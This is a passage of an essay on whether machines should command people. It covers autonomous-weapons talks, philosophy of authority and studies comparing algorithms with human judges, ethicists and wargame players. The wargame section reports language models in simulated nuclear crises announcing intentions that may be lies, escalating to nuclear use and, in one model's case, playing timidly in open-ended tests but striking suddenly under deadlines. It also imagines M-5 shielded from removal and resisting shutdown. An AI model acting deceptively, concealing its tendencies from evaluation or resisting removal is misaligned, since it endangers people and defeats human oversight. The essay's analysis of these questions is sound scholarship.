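States have found it harder to agree about weapons. They have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty covering arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The convention's expert group wrote in a draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), that "responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Under this wording, states and individuals remain responsible for "their decisions" about the weapons. It does not settle who answers if all those decisions were reasonable and the machine still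 bombs the prisoners.

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript. It had agreed on the elements of a possible instrument but had not settled whether it would be binding. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate states for the record that, as Turkey understands the text, its references to control and human judgment neither set a new legal standard nor require constant direct human control.

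A review conference in Geneva then had to decide what to do with these elements. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaigning organisations asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate binding rules and listed the erosion of accountability among the dangers of these weapons. In October, 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee resolution.

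The conference ended early on 21 November without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that states instead gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) blames the weak result on opposition from big arms producers such as the United States, Russia and Israel. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that the general laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons; states have not yet agreed on specific limits, however.

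The International Committee of the Red Cross wants more than accountability. In a statement that appears in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), it urges states to ensure that "life-and-death decisions are never handed over to machines". A state could satisfy the expert group's sentence on accountability and still hand over those decisions, as long as its officers answered for doing so.

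### Deciding and answering

In a 1999 article, Kuflik offered a way to combine machine decisions with human accountability. He distinguished six senses of "responsible". A computer can be responsible for a death by causing it, as a storm can, and it can be responsible for a task because the task is its job. But he did not think it could be morally accountable, so people who defer to one need to keep up a periodic review, which he calls background-oversight.

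Sparrow cites Kuflik as someone who would hold the designers responsible. But the duty to review makes the people who use the machine responsible too. Kuflik also warned that people become more fallible when they rely on computers so much that they lose touch with the experience behind the programs. An admiral who no longer understands how to fight a ship can't tell whether M-5 is fighting one well.

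A human general already answers for battles in which other people gave nearly all the orders. This is fair because she made some decisions herself, such as whom to put in charge, what to forbid them and whether to replace them after a disaster. With M-5, somebody would have to decide whether to give it command, which weapons it may use and whether to leave it in command after it destroys a freighter. A person can fairly answer for those decisions if she makes them with good information and has the power to change them, but an officer who commands in name only is just there to take the blame.

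Accountability therefore requires a human who answers for the machine. She must have made real decisions about it, but she doesn't have to make its decisions. If the admiral has done her job well and M-5 still knowingly does something monstrous, she can explain, compensate the victims and remove M-5 from command, but she doesn't deserve the blame.

Sparrow would forbid the use of such a machine in war. Suppose, with invented figures again, that human captains wrongly kill 50 people in ten years and courts convict someone for 30 of those deaths. A machine would wrongly kill 10, and nobody would be guilty of any of them. Sparrow's rule would keep the captains in command, and 40 more people would die so that someone could be convicted. It is hard to believe that respect for the victims requires this. The lack of a culprit is a real loss to the 10 families, but it seems better to weigh that loss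 against the lives saved than to forbid the machine because of it.

On these terms, the person who answers for decisions need not be near the ship. An admiral at a distant base could review M-5's record every month and face the families when something went wrong, while Spock took all his orders from the computer.

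## The case that people should not be ruled by a machine

Suppose M-5 decides better than any captain, people set its goals, and an admiral answers for what it does. Spock could still refuse to serve under it, on the grounds that nobody owes a machine obedience just because it is good at its job. Several philosophers have argued something similar, though most were writing about human experts.

### An adviser who is never wrong

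Himma's *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me Doesn't Give You a Right* (2007) argues against Raz's thesis that people can owe obedience to whoever helps them act better on their own reasons. He imagines an adviser who is never mistaken about morality and always tells you to do exactly what it requires. You should do everything she says, but because it is right, and you would have to do it even if she kept quiet. If she tells you to return stolen money and you keep it, you wrong the owner but not her, and she has no right to punish you.

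On this view, when M-5 orders a sailor to close a valve before the engine room floods, he must close it because people will otherwise drown. If he refuses, he wrongs the people in the engine room but not M-5.

One objection is that orders can create duties, since nobody has a duty to drive on the right until somebody picks a side. Himma replies that a driver on the wrong side does wrong because she endangers people who are following the rule, whoever made it. By the same reasoning, if M-5 sends a convoy down one of two equally good routes, the last ship has to turn once the others have.

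Under this argument, M-5 has no right to be obeyed, but people must still do nearly everything it orders, such as closing the valve. The difference is in enforcement. Raz's test depends only on how good the directives are, so Himma objects that it sets no limit on how an authority may enforce them. Under that test, a government that was right about parking could execute people for blocking fire hydrants. But being right about valves doesn't entitle M-5 to lock up a sailor who ignores it.

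Himma also thinks that people can usually give an expert's advice great weight without letting it replace their own judgement, as cancer patients do when they check their doctor's advice against recent research. But he makes an exception where the gap in ability is so large that second-guessing the expert is dangerous. A superior machine might often fall under that exception, so this part of his case weakens as machines improve.

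His most vivid argument compares two imaginary countries. The officials of Coercia always make exactly the right laws, but they despise the citizens as an inferior race and never listen to them, and the citizens would overthrow them if they could. The elected officials of Consentia are no wiser than the voters, but they listen, and the voters can remove them. Under Raz's test, Coercia's government is legitimate, and the test provides no grounds for favouring Consentia's.

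The example depends largely on the officials' contempt, which M-5 lacks. If Coercia's officials were infallible and polite but ignored complaints, many people would still prefer Consentia, though some would probably move to Coercia for the hospitals.

### What makes the expert boss

Estlund (2007) asks in *Democratic Authority*, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor knows more about your heart than you do, but her right to operate on it comes mainly from your consent. Most citizens never consented to their government, so its authority needs some other justification. Estlund thinks this justification must be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view, including many mistaken ones but not crazy or vicious ones. In his view, even if the pope has a direct line to God, governments may not coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine.

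So Spock could believe that M-5 is the best commander and still deny that it may rule people who reasonably doubt it. Anybody could have such doubts after one mock battle. If M-5 had lost fewer ships than any captain for twenty years, a sailor who rejected it simply for being a machine would start to look prejudiced, like the people who think their own race should rule, whose objections Estlund gives no weight. But a sailor who doubted M-5's judgment about which losses are worth accepting would be harder to dismiss, because a record of wins can't show whether that judgment is right.

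In a debate with Estlund, the economist Bryan Caplan made the obvious reply in *The Bossy Majority* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that if it is arrogant to boss people around because you know better, it is far more arrogant to do so when you don't. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that only machines have to justify being in charge. Kirk must also justify his command, and he can't do so by saying that he knows best once M-5 outperforms him.

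He can say he holds a commission from a service his crew chose to join, but Starfleet could give M-5 a commission too. Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006) shows that Estlund accepts that bosses can be legitimate and objects only to "because I know best" as the reason. In his view, democratic laws bind people because they come from a generally acceptable procedure that does better than tossing a coin. A jury's verdict likewise binds the jailer even when the jury was wrong. If such a procedure put M-5 in command, the procedure would make it a legitimate boss.

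### Whether a machine can demand anything

Darwall raises the more basic difficulty that authority over people is the standing to make demands of them and to hold them to account if they refuse. Suppose a financial adviser would manage your savings much better than you do. You would be foolish to ignore her, but she can't demand that you save for retirement or treat your holiday spending as disobedience.

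This is why he says Raz offers the wrong kind of reason. If someone offers you a thousand pounds to believe that the moon is hollow, you have a reason to try to believe it, but the offer isn't evidence that it's true. Similarly, the benefits of treating M-5 as your commander give you a reason to treat it that way, but they don't show that it is your commander.

Adams, in *The Relational Conception of Practical Authority*, gives the example of a stranger who tells a smoker in the street to stop smoking. The stranger is right about cigarettes, and the smoker will still want to know who he thinks he is. Adams sets four conditions for authority:

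1. The person under it already has a duty, one important enough to override her right to run her own life.
2. She is more likely to fulfil that duty by following the authority than by using her own judgement.
3. The authority understands and accepts the responsibility of command.
4. The authority is trustworthy, meaning competent and committed to the right reasons.

M-5 could easily meet the first two conditions in an emergency. But it may fail the third, because it could display the words "I accept responsibility" without grasping what it is asking of people. It may also fail the fourth, if only something that cares can be committed to a reason.

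A machine that cannot demand anything may still leave the crew with a duty to follow it, because they can make demands of one another. Sailors who sleep below decks while a helmsman steers through a minefield can insist that he use the best guide, and can hold him to account if he prefers his own hunches. If the best guide is M-5, he has to follow its instructions, but he owes this to the sailors. This is awkward for Spock, who might spend every day carrying out a computer's instructions while owing the computer nothing. He would still have one protection, because M-5 would have no claim on the crew if they decided to stop following it.

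### What Raz's defenders can reply

*Authority and Expertise* argues that experts have authority only where obeying them helps, and that it doesn't help if interpreting their orders is as hard as solving the problem itself. In a society with many conflicting outlooks, citizens may have no reason to make a policy of obeying experts, or may have reason to obey different ones. So Raz's theory of authority doesn't put economists in charge of everybody. This argument is weaker on a ship, where the whole crew has the same reason to avoid the mines and "turn left" is easier to follow than a chart.

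Raz also claimed that an authoritative directive must be someone's view about what ought to be done. Leiter Reports' *On Raz's Claim that an Authoritative Directive Must be Someone's View* (2010) discusses this claim. If it is right and M-5 produces outputs without having views, its orders are not authoritative directives. Himma (2024), in *The Nature of Authority*, reaches a similar conclusion on different grounds, arguing that only beings who are aware of themselves and of others, and who can communicate, can hold authority.

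A traffic light has no views or awareness, but drivers still have to stop when it turns red because the city has given it authority. Starfleet could give M-5 authority in the same way. Adams says an official's authority comes from the whole institution, so a particular bureaucrat need not be personally trustworthy to have it. His remedy for bad officials is a system of rules that keeps them from abusing their positions, and Starfleet could write such rules for a machine.

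However, a traffic light shows only a few signals, all of which the city chose, while M-5 gives orders that nobody at Starfleet has thought of. In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Seth Lazar suggests three conditions for saying that a system itself holds power: it can affect people substantially, it can act otherwise than it does, and nobody else has effective control over it. Once M-5 meets these conditions, it is misleading to say that the crew are really obeying Starfleet.

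Starfleet can therefore delegate its authority to M-5 only while it keeps control of the machine. Even then, the crew might have reason to object. Four complaints are worth testing separately because they differ in strength and have different remedies.

### Loyalty

Spock said that a starship runs on loyalty to one man, and Adams helps explain why that might matter. The philosopher Immanuel Kant took a walk at the same time every day, and his neighbours may have planned their routines around it. If he had stayed in bed one morning, he would have inconvenienced them but not betrayed them, because he never asked them to rely on him. A commander asks you to trust her with your life, and you both understand what that means, so she betrays you if she wastes it to win a promotion.

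M-5 also tells people to trust it with their lives. If it doesn't understand what it is asking for, it can fail the crew, but it can't betray them or be loyal to them.

Many human commanders do little better. In the First World War, generals ordered attacks from headquarters miles behind the trenches and could not have known most of the men they sent. M-5 at least shares the crew's danger, in that it would go down with the ship. Soldiers and sailors are often most loyal to the people beside them, and a crew under M-5 could still be loyal to one another and to the chief engineer.

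Consent removes most of what is left of this complaint. People often agree to work for employers who feel no loyalty to them, and although they may be missing something good, nobody has wronged them. Loyalty can also do harm, since a devoted crew may follow a captain into a disaster that a more sceptical crew would have questioned. So the argument from loyalty supports Spock's view that command by computer is "not desirable", but it doesn't give him a right to refuse it.

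### Dignity

Sparrow and Henschke worried that a machine would treat soldiers as equipment. A related complaint is that it is degrading to have your life weighed by something that cannot value it.

An impersonal method isn't always degrading. Hospitals that are short of a drug sometimes allocate it by lottery. A lottery can't value anyone, but the patients who lose have no reason to feel insulted, perhaps because it doesn't compare them with each other. M-5 does compare people, for instance when it decides whether to let three patients die so that a convoy can avoid a risk.

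Governments also weigh lives. When they decide which roads to make safer, they often put a money value on each death they expect to prevent, and some people then die on roads that were judged not worth the cost of improving. An official who reads "expected deaths: 2" in a spreadsheet may feel nothing, so if it is wrong to weigh lives without valuing them, public institutions routinely do wrong.

One answer is that the official could have valued those people, and we can blame her for failing to, whereas a machine never could have valued them. That difference is real but offers little comfort to the people on the road.

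A machine that can't respect people can't despise them either, so any insult comes from whoever put it in charge. If Starfleet installs M-5 to save on captains' salaries, the crew have good reason to feel insulted. If Starfleet installs it so that fewer sailors die, it is hard to accuse Starfleet of not valuing their lives. A sailor who chooses the machine's ship because it is more likely to come home is hardly letting anyone degrade her. But her consent doesn't cover the patients waiting for the convoy, who haven't been asked.

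### Arbitrary power

Republican philosophers say that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could stop being kind whenever he liked. Sparrow and Henschke apply this idea to machines that command soldiers. It applies even to a machine with a perfect record, just as it does to a master who has always been kind.

Lazar describes what keeps power from being arbitrary. Whoever holds it should treat like cases alike, and the people under it should be able to find out why a decision went against them and contest it. Someone should also be able to review the power-holder's conduct and remove them for persistent abuse. M-5 might be more consistent than Kirk, and investigators could run the same case through it twice, which they can't do with a captain. But it might be worse at giving its real reasons, and nobody can remove it once it has a force field around it.

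Captains in the age of sail could have a man flogged for a minor offence. Navies dealt with that by restricting captains' powers rather than replacing captains with another kind of being. This suggests that the complaint against rule by a machine is about unchecked commanders of any kind, and that proper checks on the machine could answer it.

Machines do make one part of the problem worse. Lazar says that power is more worrying when it is concentrated, and that computer systems concentrate it. His example is a company whose software informs bail decisions across many parts of the United States, so one executive's choice about what counts as fair can affect thousands of cases. Human captains differ in character, and a sailor who is afraid of one can ask for a transfer. If M-5 commands every ship, a transfer won't help, and any strange behavior will affect the whole fleet at once.

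Consent is a poor remedy for arbitrary power, because agreeing to live under it doesn't make it less arbitrary. Himma points out that if an authority rests entirely on your consent, you can end it at any moment by withdrawing consent. No warship could work that way in battle, whoever was in command. A fixed term of service and an appeals officer whom M-5 could not overrule would protect a sailor better than consent would.

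### Self-government

The sociologist A. Aneesh coined the word "algocracy" for rule by algorithm. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), Danaher argued that public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in them and understand them, and that relying on algorithms threatens both. He built on Estlund's discussion of rule by the wise. If some policies are better than others and one group reliably finds them, it is tempting to let that group rule, and algorithms could become that group. Danaher considered ways to resist such systems or adapt to them, such as human review, and doubted that any would fully remove the threat.

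Lazar gives an example from the COVID-19 pandemic. Governments wanted contact-tracing apps, but the apps could work properly on most phones only through a system designed by Google and Apple. The companies chose a design that protected privacy but couldn't help human contact tracers. They may have struck the right balance, but Lazar argues that the choice belonged to the health authorities of democratic countries.

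Central banks face a version of this complaint. Voters don't choose interest rates, and most couldn't explain how the bank sets them. But elected politicians can change the bank's instructions, and outside economists can follow its reasoning and criticize it in the newspapers. If a machine were so advanced that no outsider could follow its reasoning, voters would have nobody to tell them when it was going wrong.

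Voters can authorise a machine as they can authorise a central bank, but they also need to be able to change their minds. If people let a machine run everything for fifty years, they might keep the legal right to dismiss it but have nobody left who could do its work. Their children, who never voted for it, would be stuck with it too.

This complaint is strong against a machine that governs a country, but it hardly applies to M-5 as captain, because nobody on the *Enterprise* elected Kirk and the crew don't vote on the ship's course. The complaint matters more for the civilian government that tells Starfleet what to do.

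### A right to a human decision

European law already gives people some protection from being ruled by a machine. Under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, people have a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A bank's automated refusal of a loan can be such a decision.

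There are three exceptions. A firm may let a machine decide if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards allows it, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to review it, a right they cannot sign away.

The word "solely" leaves a loophole, since a firm could pay someone to approve automated decisions without reviewing them. In December 2023 the EU's highest court narrowed this loophole in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score.

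In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the law professor Aziz Huq examined the case for such a right, concentrating on decisions by the state. He considered whether people need it to take part in decisions, to hear the reasons for them, or to be treated as individuals. He was not persuaded that these concerns justify a general right. A human judge's thinking is also hidden from view, and human officials also judge individuals by the group they seem to belong to. He suggested that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision might serve people better.

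Huq's argument is strong if people want a human decision because they expect it to be fairer, since a prisoner who faces a biased judge gains nothing from the judge being human. The argument is weaker against someone who wants a human to decide even if he ends up worse off. If only he would be worse off, it seems reasonable to let him choose a human. A bank, for example, can review one customer's loan by hand without affecting anyone else's.

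Crew members can't each make that choice, because everyone aboard a ship follows the same course. If Spock insists that a human set it, the sailors who would have felt safer with M-5's course must follow the human's too. He can't have a private right to a human captain, though he can have a right to appeal against his own punishment or posting.

### If the machine were conscious

Consciousness alone would not qualify M-5 for command. Himma thinks that even dogs are aware enough to have personal relationships, though he says they are not persons in the moral sense, and no one thinks a dog should command people. But if M-5 were also a moral person who understood what it asked of the crew, cared what happened to them and could reason with them, it could make demands of them and answer to them in return, as Darwall requires. It could also return their loyalty, and it would value the lives it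 weighed. However, the crew might never be sure that any of this was true of M-5.

Even if people were sure that M-5 was conscious, the complaint about arbitrary power would remain. Behind a force field, M-5 would be a tyrant even if it governed well. The complaint about self-government would also remain unless M-5 became one citizen among others, which would be difficult to arrange if it could make ten thousand copies of itself before an election. Estlund's question would apply in full, because he wrote it with human experts in mind.

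M-5 would also have complaints. Starfleet built it to command and never asked whether it wanted to. If Starfleet could switch it off after one bad decision, M-5 would be subject to far more arbitrary power than its crew is. The controls that protect people from a mindless machine would have to become more like the ones we use on officers, such as suspension, a hearing and dismissal.

If a conscious M-5 accepted those controls, it would be hard to say why it should not command. When Kirk is away, the mostly human crew take orders from Spock, a Vulcan from another planet, because Spock holds a commission, follows the same rules as they do and can face a court martial. A conscious M-5 in the same position would have the same claim to their obedience. If Spock still refused to serve under it, he would need a reason that a crewman could not also use for refusing to serve under a Vulcan.

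## Whether machines decide as well as people

M-5's superiority is fictional, but whether any real machine decides better than people is a factual question. Psychologists were already testing it more than a decade before the episode aired. They began with predictions, such as whether a patient would recover or a prisoner would reoffend, because these could later be checked against what happened.

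### Formulas against clinicians

The psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of making predictions about people in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). A clinician reads a patient's file, perhaps talks to him, and forms an opinion. A formula gives each fact about the patient a fixed weight and adds up the results. Meehl found about twenty studies that compared the two, and the clinicians almost never did better than the formula.

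The formulas were simple. In one early study, psychiatric staff and a formula both predicted how patients would do after shock therapy. The formula was far more accurate, even though the staff also judged the outcomes at a meeting, which probably favored their own predictions. The formula relied partly on vague impressions of patients like those the staff formed every day, so the staff seem to have noticed the right things but combined them badly.

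Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), pooled the results of 136 studies of human health and behaviour. On average, formulas and similar methods were about 10 percent more accurate than people. They did substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis, and people did substantially better in 6 to 16 percent. In about half of the studies, there was little difference. Pollock, in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, quotes a 1996 preface in which Meehl puts the share of studies where people did substantially better at no more than 5 percent.

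More experienced clinicians did no better against the formulas than beginners did. Clinicians also did worse relative to the formulas when they had interview material, which counts against the view that a captain learns what she needs to know by meeting people face to face.

A 10 percent advantage is modest, and a tie in half the studies is weak evidence that people predict badly. But even a tie is a problem for the view that good decisions depend on understanding what is at stake, because the formulas had no such understanding.

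Meehl described one situation in which a person should overrule the formula. It predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but the person knows that he has just broken his leg. *Paul Meehl* explains that the broken leg is a fact the person can be sure of, and that it is closely linked to staying at home. Meehl thought that mental health professionals rarely had facts like that. More often they have a feeling that this patient is different. The officer who kept overriding his machine acted on such feelings, and this reduced the number of good decisions from 90 to 84.

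The exception is real, though. In most of the few studies in which clinicians did better than the formula, they had information that it lacked. Someone could add broken legs to the formula, but the next man might have measles. The formula's author would then be in the same position as whoever wrote the orders about the drifting ship.

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, weaken this argument. Meehl's formulas could use only the facts they were built to include, but a language model can take in anything written down. If it is given the fact of the man's broken leg, it will probably predict that he stays at home. A person then has an advantage only when they know something the machine hasn't been given. On a ship there may be many such facts, such as an odd noise in the engine room or a navigator who hasn't slept, but the crew could report them to a computer as easily as to a captain.

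### Defendants whom nobody released

A clinician's prediction doesn't change whether a patient recovers, so it can be checked against the outcome. Decisions are harder to score because we often can't see what would have happened otherwise. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. If she jails him, nobody finds out whether he would have come back to court if released.

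The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues found a way round this in a 2018 study of bail in New York City. State law required judges there to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear in court. The researchers had the records of about 758,000 defendants from 2008 to 2013, and trained a program to predict that risk from the charge and the defendant's criminal record and age, without using race.

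The comparison between the program and the judges relied on some judges being more lenient than others, and on chance largely determining which judge hears a case. In an invented example, a lenient judge and a strict judge each see 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 fail to appear, and the strict judge releases 80, of whom 14 fail to appear.

The program then picks the 10 riskiest people to jail from the 90 the lenient judge released. If 8 of those 10 were among the 18 who failed to appear, the program leaves 80 people released and 10 failures, compared with the strict judge's 14. The lenient judge actually released all 80 of those people, so nobody has to guess what a jailed person would have done.

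The program beat the stricter judges on this kind of comparison. Kleinberg and colleagues also ran a broader simulation, in which they did have to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved, using released defendants with similar records. In that simulation, the program could have cut failures to appear by about 25 percent without jailing more people, or jailed about 42 percent fewer people without raising the number of failures to appear. The judges had released nearly half of the riskiest 1 percent of defendants, and more than half of those failed to appear.

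Judges see things that the program doesn't, such as how a defendant behaves in court and whether his family has come. If people are good at spotting unusual but decisive facts that a formula misses, this information should improve the judges' decisions. Kleinberg and colleagues tested this by building a second program that only predicted what the judges would do. It did better than the judges it imitated. What the judges added by looking at the defendant seems to have been mostly noise, perhaps from their mood or his appearance.

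A judge might reply that she has other aims. She may risk a missed court date but not a murder, or she may worry about jailing too many black defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues checked both concerns in a simulation. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and this could be achieved while also reducing racial disparities. They couldn't check every aim a judge might have, such as sparing a man who would lose his job after a week in jail.

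The program only ranks defendants by risk. Someone still has to decide how many people to jail, and so how many missed court dates must be prevented to justify holding one more person before trial. Goldfarb and Lindsay describe this division between prediction and judgement, and the program is better only at prediction. The result also comes from a simulation that assumes courts follow the program, which judges may not do.

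Other programs are less impressive. American courts use one called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. In an experiment described in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Dressel and Farid recruited 400 people online, most with little or no knowledge of criminal justice, and showed each of them 50 short descriptions of real defendants. The participants were right 62 percent of the time on average, and COMPAS was right 65 percent.

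*The limits of human predictions of recidivism* repeats the experiment and gets much the same result under the same conditions. But algorithms predicted better than people on three other sets of data, and the gap was largest when participants weren't told after each answer whether they had been right. Judges seldom find out either, so these conditions are closer to a courtroom. Even so, 65 percent accuracy is poor, because it means that a machine that predicts crime better than people can still be wrong about roughly one defendant in three.

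### Advice that people rate highly

Kirk and McCoy could accept all of this, because neither said that machines were bad at forecasting. Kirk said that M-5 could not make value judgements. Researchers have tested language models on tasks closer to value judgement.

Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, compared advice on 50 dilemmas from GPT-4o, then OpenAI's newest model, and the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". The 900 people who rated the advice found the model's slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, nuance was the only quality on which they saw no significant difference.

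Eyal Aharoni and colleagues had found something similar with an older model, GPT-4. In their study, described in Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Humans in Moral Judgments*, 299 American adults rated moral evaluations by people and by the model without knowing which was which. They preferred the model's on almost every measure, including virtuousness. The human evaluations came from undergraduates, who are much easier to outperform than Appiah.

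These results count against the expectation that a machine's moral advice would sound crass, but they don't show that the advice was right. Bail decisions could be checked against whether the defendant came to court, but the raters had no such outcome to check. Suppose a reader asks whether to tell his sister about her husband's debts. The raters would read two answers and report which one seemed better, without ever learning what happened to the sister. Even if they did find out, they might still disagree about whether it was for the best.

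Ratings also depend on things other than the advice itself. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to Aharoni and colleagues, attributes the model's high ratings to the way its answers were written. Myers and Everett found in 2025 that people trust a human moral adviser more than a machine even when the two give identical advice.

More seriously, raters can share a mistake. A panel of slave owners would have given high marks to a column about treating slaves kindly and low marks to one that told them to free their slaves. An adviser trained to please that panel would have looked like a moral expert. The 900 raters may well have better values, but a test that uses their approval as its standard can't show where they are wrong.

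The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that people should be skeptical of tests of AI's ethical ability. That seems right, although the same caution applies to Appiah, since nobody has checked his answers against the truth either. Dillion and colleagues' study can establish only that the model is as good as a respected ethicist at writing advice that people approve of. Unlike a sailor who gets an order, a reader of the column can also think the advice over and ignore it.

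### One appeal, 31 judges and a model

Judges' decisions bind people, so a test on legal cases is closer to a test of command. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated with GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 American federal judges. Each judge had decided an appeal in an international war crimes case. The four versions of the case varied how sympathetic the defendant was and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent.

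Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy for the defendant did not. The judges were kinder to the sympathetic defendant, and precedent made little difference to them. Law students who had taken the same test behaved more like GPT-4o. Posner and Saran reworded their instructions to make the model act more like a judge, but it didn't work.

GPT-4o did better by the official standard, which was to follow precedent and ignore whether the defendant seemed likeable. But a *Washington Post* column, reproduced in University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, points out that being swayed by "legally irrelevant" facts might show either the judges' fallibility or their wisdom. People who think machines can't judge will say that the judges considered the defendant as a person while GPT-4o applied the rules, and people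 who trust machines will say that the judges were lenient with a war criminal because they liked him.

The experiment can't settle whether machines decide as well as people, because it shows only what influenced each one's decisions. You can't call either better without first deciding whether sympathy should count, and the two sides disagree about that. The sample is also small, with 31 judges split across four versions of the case, or only about eight per version.

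Models do not always apply the law strictly. Scher (2026) tested whether GPT-4 Turbo, another older model, would agree with the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, about whether legal text was ambiguous in eight cases. The model disagreed with the court half the time, which is about as well as a coin toss would do. Eight cases are very few, and the court could have been wrong in some of them, but the result does not support using the model as a judge.

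In a lecture covered in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner argued that language models are unlikely to replace human judges anytime soon, though they already influence legal decisions.

### A crisis near Taiwan

Command is difficult to test directly because that would require a real war, so armies use wargames instead. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) recruited 214 people with backgrounds in the military, intelligence, government or academic research and put them into 48 teams. They ran the same game with three language models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. All three models are now old, so the results provide little evidence about current machines.

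The players advised the American president in a fictional crisis near Taiwan, where an American carrier group faced many small Chinese militia vessels. The president's priorities were, in order, to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships, and avoid escalating the crisis. In the first move, the players decided how the fleet could use a new AI weapon. In the second, the weapon had misfired and caused casualties among the Chinese crews, and the players had to plan what to do about China's response.

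Of the 21 possible actions over the two moves, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. On the rest, the models differed from the experts and from each other. All three chose to hold fire unless fired upon more often than the experts did, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o also made more use of the AI weapon for picking targets, and GPT-3.5 chose to fire at the Chinese vessels more often than the other two models did.

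GPT-3.5 fired at the Chinese vessels more often when the researchers included the president's priorities in its instructions, even though one of those priorities was to avoid escalation. Perhaps the model gave more weight to protecting American lives, which came first on the list. An officer might do the same, but commanders would want to know about this before using the model with a real fleet.

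The models were also poor at simulating people. Each model simulated a team of players talking to each other, and the conversations had what Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony". Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what the teams did. A commander with this weakness would have trouble predicting an enemy's actions.

Lamparth and colleagues designed the game to have no best action, so a model that disagreed with the experts had not made a mistake. They also told the models to imitate human players, not to play as well as possible. The study therefore measures how closely three models resembled a group of experts, and a superior machine would not resemble them very closely. The fall from 16 to 10 to 9 does not show that newer models were worse at war.

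### Twenty-one simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used newer models and let them play to win. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as the leaders of two rival nuclear powers, for a total of 329 turns. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself.

On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted what the other would do, announced an intention, which could be a lie, and then privately chose an action. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the game occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one and revealed the accident only to that side.

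In 20 of the 21 games (95 percent), at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. The exception was a 40-turn game between two copies of GPT-5.2. In 76 percent of games, at least one side threatened a full strategic nuclear strike. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases an accident escalated an already extreme choice by GPT-5.2.

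Eight of the options were concessions, from a minimal one up to surrender, and no model chose any of them in any game. The mildest thing the models did was return to the starting position, in 6.9 percent of their moves. None of Payne's models would have found the settlement that ended the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, in which the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba and the United States promised not to invade and quietly agreed to take its own missiles out of Turkey.

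GPT-5.2 played very differently when games had a deadline. Without one, it was restrained and lost all four of its games against other models. With one, it won six out of eight, sometimes by launching a sudden nuclear attack near the end. Anyone who tested it only in the open-ended games would have thought it safe, even timid. Payne concedes that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the stories, since each scenario had its own story.

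The other models misread GPT-5.2 for the same reason. Gemini wrote that its opponent might be "crying wolf" to hide a real strike, but then predicted only a threat and lost to a nuclear attack on that turn. This fits Johnson's warning that machines do badly when an enemy changes the rules. But people have made the same mistake many times. Germany's invasion in 1941, for example, surprised Stalin despite plenty of warnings.

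Payne had no human players, so his games can't show that people would have done better. The rules may also partly explain the lack of concessions. The instructions described one of the two leaders as a risk-taker, some scenarios included a warning to one side that "this opportunity may not come again", and the models won by gaining ground. Experts with the same instructions might have been aggressive too. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial and says nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions.

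It is also unclear how a model treats a war that it may recognise as fiction. It could use nuclear weapons in a game because nobody dies in a game, and its choices would then be weak evidence of what it would do with real missiles. But it might also make the opposite mistake to M-5, which took an exercise for a real attack, and go on treating everything as a game when the missiles were real. No safe test can rule that out.

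Companies have released stronger models since Payne's tournament, but nobody seems to have published a rerun of his games with the models of late 2026. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (August 2026) is the closest work. It tests leading models in scenarios about escalation, the spread of nuclear weapons and arms control. Arms control is a useful addition because a leader can only succeed at it by giving something up. But the benchmark evaluates the models' tendencies, so somebody still has to decide which tendencies a good leader would have.

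### What a good score leaves out

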